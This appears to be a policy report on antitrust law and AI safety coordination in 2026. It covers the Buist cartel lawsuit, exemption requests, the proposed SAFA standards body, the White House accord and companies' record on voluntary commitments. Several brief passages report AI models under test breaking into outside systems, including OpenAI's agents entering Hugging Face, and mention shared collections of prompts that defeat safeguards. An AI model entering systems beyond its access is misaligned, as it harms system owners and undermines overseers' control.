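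Cartels usually operate in secret, but the plaintiffs say the companies formed this one through a public offer and acceptance. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the filing contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver from antitrust law, and the plaintiffs treat this as proof that the companies knew the legal risk.

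The alleged harm is unusual too, because nobody's subscription price went up. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for future improvements as well as today's model. If improvements slow and the monthly price stays the same, subscribers get less for their money. The plaintiffs call this a "quality-adjusted overcharge" in their complaint.

This is probably the weakest part of the case. The plaintiffs concede in their complaint that the effect on products has not yet appeared, but argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives. To get damages, they would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after the alleged agreement, which doesn't look much like a slowdown, though it could have released something better without the agreement.

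It is also unclear whether the companies made an agreement. Four executives publicly endorsed an aim, but their endorsements set no common speed, date or threshold. The companies can say that each made its own decision, or that they were asking the government for rules, which the law generally protects. The plaintiffs have tried to address both defenses in advance. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they don't object to a company slowing down alone, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they accept lobbying for regulation or even for an exemption. They object to a private pact, and records of the working group would be much better evidence of one than social media posts. The plaintiffs will probably see those records only if the judge lets the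 case proceed.

A federal judge in California recently dismissed an antitrust claim that another group of ChatGPT users had brought against Microsoft, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That claim was about OpenAI's obligation to use Microsoft's cloud, an arrangement between a supplier and its customer, so the dismissal is a poor guide to *Buist*.

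By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had responded. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court set the first case conference for 23 December. The judge had not certified a class or ruled on any of the allegations.

### The request for an exemption

In his essay, Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. But AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (a moat is a barrier that keeps competitors out). The broad exemption would go much further than Amodei's waiver. Rivals can already hold many safety conversations lawfully, but a joint slowdown is close to what courts condemn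 outright.

Gold (2026) reported on 17 September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier that year. According to the *Buist* complaint, filed on 18 September, Congress has enacted no exemption.

Some lawyers think the companies don't need an antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), an exchange among competition experts published in November, includes several who agree. One concedes that fear of lawsuits may deter some useful cooperation but sees little reason to add special exceptions to the law, since a standards body could work within the existing rules. Another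 would rather have the government regulate AI in advance, arguing that the big developers have already shown that their incentives don't protect the public.

A larger group wants the Justice Department and the FTC to explain how they would apply the law. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public whether to write new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, replied that they should create safe harbours (defined conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge) for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. A former FTC general counsel called the inquiry timely and welcome in a comment for the Mercatus Center. According to an article in Just Security, a researcher who finds a weakness in several companies' models may need a slow legal review before contacting a rival,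 and a busy one may not bother to ask for it.

Most of the Chamber's contributors also preferred guidance to an exemption. One reasoned that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance when the technology changes, while a statute might preserve a bad rule. The same contributor warned that agencies should not be allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all, because the engineers' case may forbid it and advocates of other social goals would soon want the same treatment.

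Some proposed safe harbours would help AI companies less than they appear to. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, suggests restoring an old antitrust safety zone for health care as a starting point. That zone required data from at least five companies, and no company's data could make up more than a quarter of any statistic. Three or four frontier developers could not meet the first condition, and the largest might fail the second. ITIF also wants the agencies to give broader protection to sharing aggregated, anonymous or older data, but old data is of little use in a security emergency.

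Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until better leadership arrives in Washington. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Such suspicion has a precedent in 1969, when the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. The companies settled. One of the Chamber's contributors opposes a general exemption because industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

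The companies already share warnings about model copying, have backed a common training opt-out and have begun work on a standards body. They have done this without a broad exemption from competition law, which weakens the case for one, whatever their motives. Clearer guidance would probably speed up such work and might extend it to unreleased models. A broad exemption is necessary mainly for a joint slowdown, where the risk of abuse is also greatest.

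### Lawful routes

| Route | What it protects | Where the protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| Review letter from the Justice Department | The department states whether it currently intends to challenge a described plan | It can change its mind, and the letter doesn't bind courts, states or private plaintiffs |
| Registered joint research | Courts apply the rule of reason, and plaintiffs who win get actual damages instead of triple | The statute excludes agreements that restrict output |
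| Standards body | The same protection for an organisation with open and balanced procedures | It covers the organisation, not the companies that take part |
| Exchange of cyber threat information | A statutory exemption from antitrust law | It covers threats and defences, not joint decisions about products |
| Legal mandate or government supervision | Companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring | A legislature has to act first; informal official approval is not enough |
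| Separate adoption of an outsider's rule | Without an agreement, section 1 doesn't apply | Any company can drop the rule whenever it likes |

A review letter suits companies that have a specific plan and can wait for an answer. They could, for instance, describe a common biology test and list the information the tester would keep confidential. Several of the Chamber's contributors favour this route, though one does so only if the agencies reply promptly. A letter would not have prevented the *Buist* lawsuit, but the defendants could have used it in court.

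The National Cooperative Research and Production Act would cover much of the work behind a shared limit, such as experiments and prototype tests. Felstead suggests amending the Act to permit output restrictions that respond to a specific danger, for a limited time and under review. The cyber exemption may not protect the exchange of warnings about every kind of model copying, because its definition of a threat leaves out conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. The exemption is also temporary, and it lapsed for several weeks in late 2025.

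The cleanest solution Felstead offers is a law that obliges developers to stop when a model crosses a stated threshold. Government encouragement is a poor substitute for such a law. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support prices, and they later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that this gave them no immunity. Signing a pledge at the White House therefore doesn't make every later agreement between the signatories lawful. The Defense Production Act has offered a middle option, since companies that follow an agreement sponsored and supervised by officials under the act gain a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it for medical supplies in 2020, but Congress renews the act only for limited periods.

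A company needs no permission to adopt a rule that an outsider has published. A think tank could publish a limit on AI help with biological weapons, and each company could decide alone whether to adopt it. The companies must not bargain over it privately. In a 1939 case, a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked each for the same restrictions. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement from what the distributors then did, without proof that they had spoken to one another. The think tank would do better not to collect promises that depend on what rivals promise. Avoiding such promises makes the rule legally safer but weaker in practice, because no company has committed to the others to follow it.

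### Buying training data together

Competition law also protects people who sell to a buyers' cartel, a group of competing buyers who agree on the most they will pay. Courts treat such agreements much like price fixing by sellers. In 1948 the Supreme Court let farmers sue sugar refiners who had agreed on a common formula for the price they paid for sugar beets.

Developers that buy archives from publishers are in a similar position to the refiners. Suppose an archive is worth $10 million to each of three developers. If one refuses to pay a fair price, the publisher can sell to the other two, and the one that refused would have a worse model. If all three agree to offer no more than $2 million, the publisher has to choose between $6 million in total and nothing. Publishers would then have less money for new reporting or books, which would eventually hurt readers and developers too.

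Joint buying can be lawful, as when small buyers pool their purchases to save on paperwork and remain free to buy elsewhere. The largest developers would find it harder to justify, because they may account for most of the demand for training licences. A common technical format for refusing training, such as the opt-out signal of October 2026, doesn't fix a price. It would become suspect if the companies also agreed never to pay for pages whose owners had stayed silent.

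Separate deals don't guarantee standardised and non-discriminatory terms, and Christian Peukert argues in ProMarket that without such terms only the largest AI companies will be able to get licensed content. An independent licensing body could publish one set of terms for every developer and leave publishers free to make their own deals. American songwriters have long licensed music through bodies of this kind, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that their blanket licences were not illegal per se. The developers should not take part in setting the price.

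### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

People who call safety rules a moat for large developers assume that the rules cost small developers a larger share of their revenue. This is true of fixed costs. A $3 million audit (an invented figure) would take 0.03% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $30 million. A fee that rises with revenue would solve most of this problem. California already applies its strictest requirements only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although a small company can also build a dangerous model.

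Other costs grow with use, so a smaller company with monitoring like OpenAI's might need roughly the same percentage of extra computing. A shared test can save small developers money. Just Security argues that unclear antitrust law itself burdens startups more, because they have fewer lawyers.

Open-weight developers can't monitor how people use a downloaded model, and if it fails a test, they can't withdraw it or repair every copy. A rule that requires those things bans open weights in practice, however low the fee. Such a ban may be justified for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. But a rule based only on how dangerous a model is, tested for example by what it can do after a set amount of fine-tuning, would give open-weight developers a chance to pass. If the drafters reject such a test without explaining why, the accusation that the rule is meant to keep out competitors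 becomes more believable.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 law article, argues that regulation doesn't have to hurt newcomers and can help companies that build products on top of AI models. It suggests that the present market structure may be what holds these companies back. This is a fair answer to the claim that all rules favour incumbents, but it doesn't show that a safety rule written by the incumbents would help anyone else.

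Who gets to vote on the rule may matter more than its cost. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit learned that an American fire-safety association might approve plastic conduit in its model code. They recruited new members to pack the annual meeting and defeated the proposal. The vote was formally open and the stated concern was fire safety, but the Supreme Court later refused to shield the main organiser from antitrust liability. A developer of open models would therefore have good reason to ask about its share of the votes before the cost of the audit.

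## The agreements and bodies proposed in 2026

In 2026, frontier developers worked on two plans for common safety rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began designing a standards body called SAFA, and six companies signed an accord at the White House. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had resisted a new regulator, did more than any other executives to bring about the accord.

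### How the plan for a standards body arose

On 14 July Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. According to 金融界, he preferred a body modelled on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator, to a new federal agency. Testing on this scale requires a lot of computing power and experts whom AI companies also want to hire, so Hassabis expected the funding to "mostly come from industry", as quoted in The Straits Times.

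Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, credits this essay with starting talks between the three companies. People familiar with the matter told The Information that the talks began before 12 September, when Dario Amodei published his own essay on slowing AI development. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September.

The companies first wanted the government to take part. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order to create one, according to unnamed sources cited by 李. 李 says the order stalled because Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it, while Stan reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both could be true, since Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within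 the industry before the government stepped in further, and the three went ahead on their own.

On 14 September Huang publicly called predictions of catastrophe irresponsible and said that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science". Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and Meta might have to meet standards written by its competitors. The three founders have interests too, because they sell the leading models and would write the rules for everyone else's. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to those companies writing them.

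### What pacing means and how to measure it

Amodei uses "pacing the frontier" to mean slowing development enough for safeguards to keep up. Developers would still build stronger models.

The word covers several practices. A company can delay its own work, as Anthropic did when Amodei followed up his essay on 30 November by postponing the next pretraining run for at least six weeks. A company can also make each step depend on passing a safety check, and OpenAI has proposed that developers do this together. Several companies can also agree on a ceiling for how capable their models may become over some period. Unlike a delay by one company, a shared ceiling requires a measure of capability that every company accepts.

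Computing power is the obvious quantity to limit because a company can count it before training starts. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a ceiling at California's threshold would not have restricted them.

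This is a good reason to measure models' capabilities instead. But a company can test a model only after at least partly training it, so it may not learn that it has crossed the ceiling until the dangerous model already exists. A workable agreement would probably need to use computing power to decide which training runs deserve attention, and capability tests during and after those runs. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so counting it would remain useful.

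If algorithms matter this much, postponing a training run by six weeks also slows a company by less than six weeks, because researchers can use the time to improve the methods for the postponed run.

Amodei prefers legal requirements to voluntary commitments. He argued in an earlier essay that the time had come to go beyond the transparency laws Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois. He took the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his model because aircraft, like AI models, are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. A manufacturer can't sell a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified it. Hassabis's model, FINRA, is a private body with public powers rather than a government agency like the FAA. The three companies are now planning roughly a purely voluntary group, which is not what either executive was asking for.

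### SAFA as reported

Most of what is publicly known about SAFA's design comes from unnamed sources in The Information's report of 24 September. OpenAI had confirmed the talks nine days earlier. The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and its name and functions were still provisional.

SAFA would support third-party tests of models before release. It would also write rules for reporting safety and security incidents and set qualifications for auditors. 金融界 reports that SAFA would also turn companies' existing voluntary promises into specific practices. A promise to protect a model's weights, for example, could become a list of security measures that an auditor can check.

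Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed in 2026 that models under test had got into outside systems, but each company decided for itself what to disclose and when. A common rule could define what counts as an incident, set a deadline for reporting it and specify who must receive the report. Other developers could then learn of a fault before it appeared in their own models.

The founders' models would presumably be evaluated first. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be left out of the first round, but 李's sources expect SAFA's standards to apply to them if their models become capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation. This could spare small developers an expensive process they don't need, but it would also let the founders influence when their competitors' models need evaluation.

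The working group had not settled who could join or whether SAFA would run its own tests. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, already does some of this work. Some members of the group wanted SAFA to add to CAISI's tests, but they had not agreed on how to divide the work. SAFA could write standards with a small staff and published information, but to test unreleased models it would also need expensive computing, tight security and access to its founders' most valuable secrets.

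Enforcement is the largest gap. Stan notes that nobody has set out what SAFA could do to a company that ignored its standards.

Unnamed sources say the candidates for its leading posts include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. 金融界 reports that the companies have approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. 李 cautions that the companies hadn't contacted everyone on the list and that some may no longer be under consideration.

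Two possible scientific advisers know the field well but would have conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which ties him to a company SAFA would oversee, and he advises CAISI, a government body whose work might overlap with SAFA's. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, an evaluator that might later seek SAFA's approval. SAFA could keep advisers out of decisions that affect their own organisations, but it would have to do this often because the field has so few experts.

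SAFA would have more power to act than the Frontier Model Forum, which its founders already belong to, and could take part directly in testing. Someone who had worked with the Forum told The Information that a new organisation might not solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create one to respond to public worry.

### FINRA's powers and the ones SAFA would lack

In 1938 Congress let brokers form associations to police their own members under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the main association merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers, and members' fees pay for most of its work.

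FINRA's power starts with compulsory membership. A firm that trades securities with the public has to register with the SEC and, with narrow exceptions, join FINRA. FINRA can then demand records and testimony from its members, and it can bar a broker who refuses. It can also impose fines, and in 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $13 million to customers.

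Expulsion is FINRA's most severe penalty, because a firm without membership can no longer deal with the public. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, partly because expulsion without that review might let a private body exercise government power unchecked.

The SEC also supervises FINRA's other work. It publishes most proposed rules for comment and must approve them before they take effect. It inspects FINRA and can reduce or cancel the penalties FINRA imposes. This protects brokers from unfair treatment and the public from lax enforcement, though not perfectly. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that its staff had missed credible warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud.

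Membership in SAFA would be voluntary, because no law requires a developer to join, and the companies plan to run it without federal oversight. Fines and expulsion are still undecided. The founders could write fines into a contract, but a member could resign rather than accept the contract's next version. An expelled developer could keep selling its models. It would lose a certificate and some goodwill, which might matter to a bank choosing a supplier but not to most people who use a chatbot.

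Membership in the brokers' association was voluntary for more than forty years, until 1983. Firms could choose direct supervision by the SEC instead, but most joined because the law let members give one another wholesale discounts that they denied to outsiders. SAFA would need to offer a comparable reward for joining. It could reserve some security warnings for members, or government departments could buy only certified models. But rivals who deny outsiders a commercial benefit without a law allowing it risk an antitrust suit, so the safest rewards would have to come from customers or the government.

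### The White House accord

The six companies signed their accord on 29 September, five days after the news of SAFA. Five people told Politico that Zuckerberg was its chief architect. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces the idea to a state dinner for Chinese president Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft to the other executives before their lunch with Trump. Huang gathered support among the guests.

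Within a few weeks, Zuckerberg had opposed one plan for common rules and written another. He may have wanted to prevent a stricter system, or he may have objected to a body run by three of his competitors and preferred a pledge that Meta could help write. He told reporters that the accord was "a start" and something the whole industry could join.

The document is titled *The White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to future superhuman systems. It has one page of text and one page of signatures.

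Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Sam Altman was giving a keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both companies also sell other developers' models through their cloud services, so the accord leaves out two of the main routes by which businesses get AI.

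Each signatory made four commitments:

1. It will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It will also ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
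3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company acts on them.

This closely resembles how listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee of the board. That system works because accountants measure every company's profits by the same published rules. AI has no equivalent rules yet, so two external auditors could both report that the controls work even if one company's controls would stop a dangerous model and the other's would only record it.

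The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which is much of what SAFA would do. The accord brings Meta and Nvidia into that work from the beginning, but it gives the meetings no staff, voting rules or timetable. The two efforts could complement each other if the six companies agreed on standards and SAFA approved the auditors.

The accord sets no penalty for breaking its commitments. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Duball reports that he argued it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. This is a fair point about inspectors who lack training and access, but an odd defence of this accord, because the third commitment requires an outsider to do that.

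The accord acknowledges that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed the accord was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Congress had little to offer as an alternative. Johnson said that technical progress had made the House's earlier recommendations on AI obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach.

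### The task force and its deadlines

Five days after the signing, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names its leaders as the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC. By mid-October the task force had begun work and told developers to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The warning is stronger than the accord's language, but the accord gives the task force no penalty to impose.

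The FTC's presence may still matter because the agency can sue companies that deceive consumers, as it has often done over broken privacy promises. It could sue a developer that advertised an independent audit and never had one. It would find it harder to sue a company that hired an auditor but gave it little to do.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which the White House published that evening and Stan sets out:

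- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Outsiders can easily check whether a company publishes a roadmap and whether it names an auditor by the end of December. The January commitments are harder to check, because the standards are internal and the companies promise only to aim for a board meeting. The order is also awkward, because the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor will presumably check. That could help if the auditor comments on the drafts, but an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent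 when it later judges the results.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still described the accord as "nonbinding". A company that misses a deadline will have to explain itself to the task force and the press, but there are no other automatic consequences.

| | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
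| Companies | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; wider membership undecided | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| Duties | Common standards for testing before release, incident reports and security | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an external audit and a board committee |
| Checker | Auditors that SAFA has qualified, and perhaps SAFA itself | An auditor that each company chooses and hires |
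| Sanction | Not set out | None |
| Date | Launch planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Signed 29 September 2026; deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

### Data and harmful outputs

The accord doesn't limit what data companies may collect, how long they may keep users' conversations or what they may train on. SAFA's reported functions don't cover these subjects either, although its security standards might make stored conversations harder to steal. The companies have dealt with data separately, in different groups. Meta and xAI, which signed the accord, did not join the common opt-out from AI training. Microsoft backed the opt-out a month after it declined to sign the accord.

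The accord's closest thing to a shared limit on outputs is its rule that models must not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. This rule covers what a model does on its own initiative, and the accord has no matching rule about helping a user to hack. Companies promise to monitor biological and chemical risks, but the accord sets no limit on how much help a model may give. If a model gave useful advice on making a toxin, the company would have to fix the "issue", but would itself decide whether the advice was serious enough to count as one. The accord doesn't mention sexual images of children, self-harm or election fraud.

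SAFA has a better chance of producing output limits, because running a common test requires deciding what to test for. Its staff would have to choose the hazards, write the questions and say how many harmful answers are too many. The Dumfries House Principles appeared in December without any such testing body to support them. If SAFA published a pass mark for help with biological weapons and its members agreed not to release a model that failed, that would be a full shared limit, whereas publishing scores alone would not create one.

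## Whether companies keep voluntary promises

Both SAFA and the White House accord would rely on companies keeping promises that neither scheme can enforce. Many of the same companies made similar promises to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024, and researchers have since checked whether they kept them. The chemical and nuclear industries have policed themselves for much longer, with very different results.

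### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden White House obtained eight commitments from AI companies, including promises to have people attack their models to find flaws, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, mark AI-generated images and sound, and publish what their models can do. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

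Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues.

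The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, and none earned full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to publicize even without the commitment.

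Scoring from public documents can make a company look worse than it is. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could guard its weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. It might have a good security reason for saying nothing. But at least one company met each indicator on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making their weights easier to steal.

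The method can also give companies more credit than they deserve. Eight of them made no models that produce images or sound, yet they got all four points for marking such content. Those four points are worth 13 percentage points, as much as Apple's entire score. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

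A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything, because a company may have planned the same work before it signed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The Forum may have helped, but its members are also large developers with the staff to document their work, and all six signed in the first round. The July text also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never built one could argue that it had promised nothing.

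The big developers therefore did much of what they could easily show, but gave little evidence of how they protect their most valuable asset. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done for each commitment, for example six months after signing. The White House accord of 2026 does not require this.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The main Seoul promise was easier to check because each company had to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four more joined later. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

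Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks when the Seoul summit opened. The start-up Magic followed in July 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Naver, a South Korean internet company, also published one that year. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia followed in early 2025, most of them just before the Paris summit. xAI produced only a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took about six months to publish it.

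That made 12 companies by May 2025, the number given in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). In November 2025 eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework, including all three Chinese ones: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The Seoul commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline.

In 2026 the largest signatories have stronger reasons to maintain a safety framework than their Seoul promise. California now requires one from large developers of the models trained with the most computing power. Mistral AI, another Seoul signatory, has signed the EU's code of practice, whose safety chapter requires a framework for the most capable models. OpenAI, one of the first to publish a framework, began rewriting it in August.

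Publishing a safety framework is also much easier than following it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. It found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that Anthropic and G42 had at least promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

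Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has delivered

The Frontier Model Forum took 20 months to produce its main achievement, an agreement on exchanging safety information. It announced in March 2025 that every member had signed (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as prompts that get past safeguards; threats, such as attempts to break into a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons.

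Eleven months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of prompts that defeat safeguards. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance on questions that could serve either peaceful or harmful research. The Forum didn't publish how many warnings members had exchanged or how many flaws they had fixed as a result. Some secrecy is sensible because the details would help attackers, but the Forum could publish yearly totals and typical repair times without describing any flaws.

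Outsiders can check the rest of the Forum's work more easily. It began a series of technical reports on safety frameworks in April 2025, and a fund it supports has made research grants since April 2024. Anyone can read the reports and see who received the grants, but this information doesn't show whether a member handles its own models more safely.

The Frontier Model Forum's membership has grown slowly. The Forum says Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in May 2024. Those six companies don't include xAI, Nvidia, any Chinese developer, or Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in 2026. In its February update, the Forum said it would try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership.

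In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued that people should not confuse sharing information with reporting incidents, because the two serve different purposes. The distinction is useful because a warning to rivals helps them repair their products, while a report to the government lets someone outside the industry question the company that had the accident. The Forum's agreement covers warnings between companies, so a member could send its rivals excellent warnings and still break every promise in its own safety framework.

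### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

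The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to carry out certain activities but did not set how much pollution they had to cut. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for failing.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other companies. They used the US government's records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, which covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 were members in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's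 emissions with an estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and sector were more likely to be members. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for each company's fixed characteristics. That second test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

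Some of the result could have innocent explanations. Members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. The industry as a whole also cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Progress sped up after 1990, but mostly among non-members, perhaps because the programme drew critics' attention to companies that had stayed out.

King and Lenox think some members used the programme to hide poor conduct. If nobody inspects the members and they all display the same badge, the public can't tell a careful company from a careless one. The programme later changed, and the trade magazine Chemical Processing describes its compliance and auditing rules as mandatory.

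Like the early version, the White House accord prescribes activities but sets no limit on how often a model may cause harm. AI researchers also have less data than King and Lenox had, because no law makes developers publish a yearly count of their models' harmful acts. Without it, a similar comparison of companies inside and outside the accord would be almost impossible today.

### The nuclear operators' institute

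American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and they pay for it themselves. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member. INPO's inspectors visit plants, assess how staff run them and share the best practices they find. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, told Camacho that these reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

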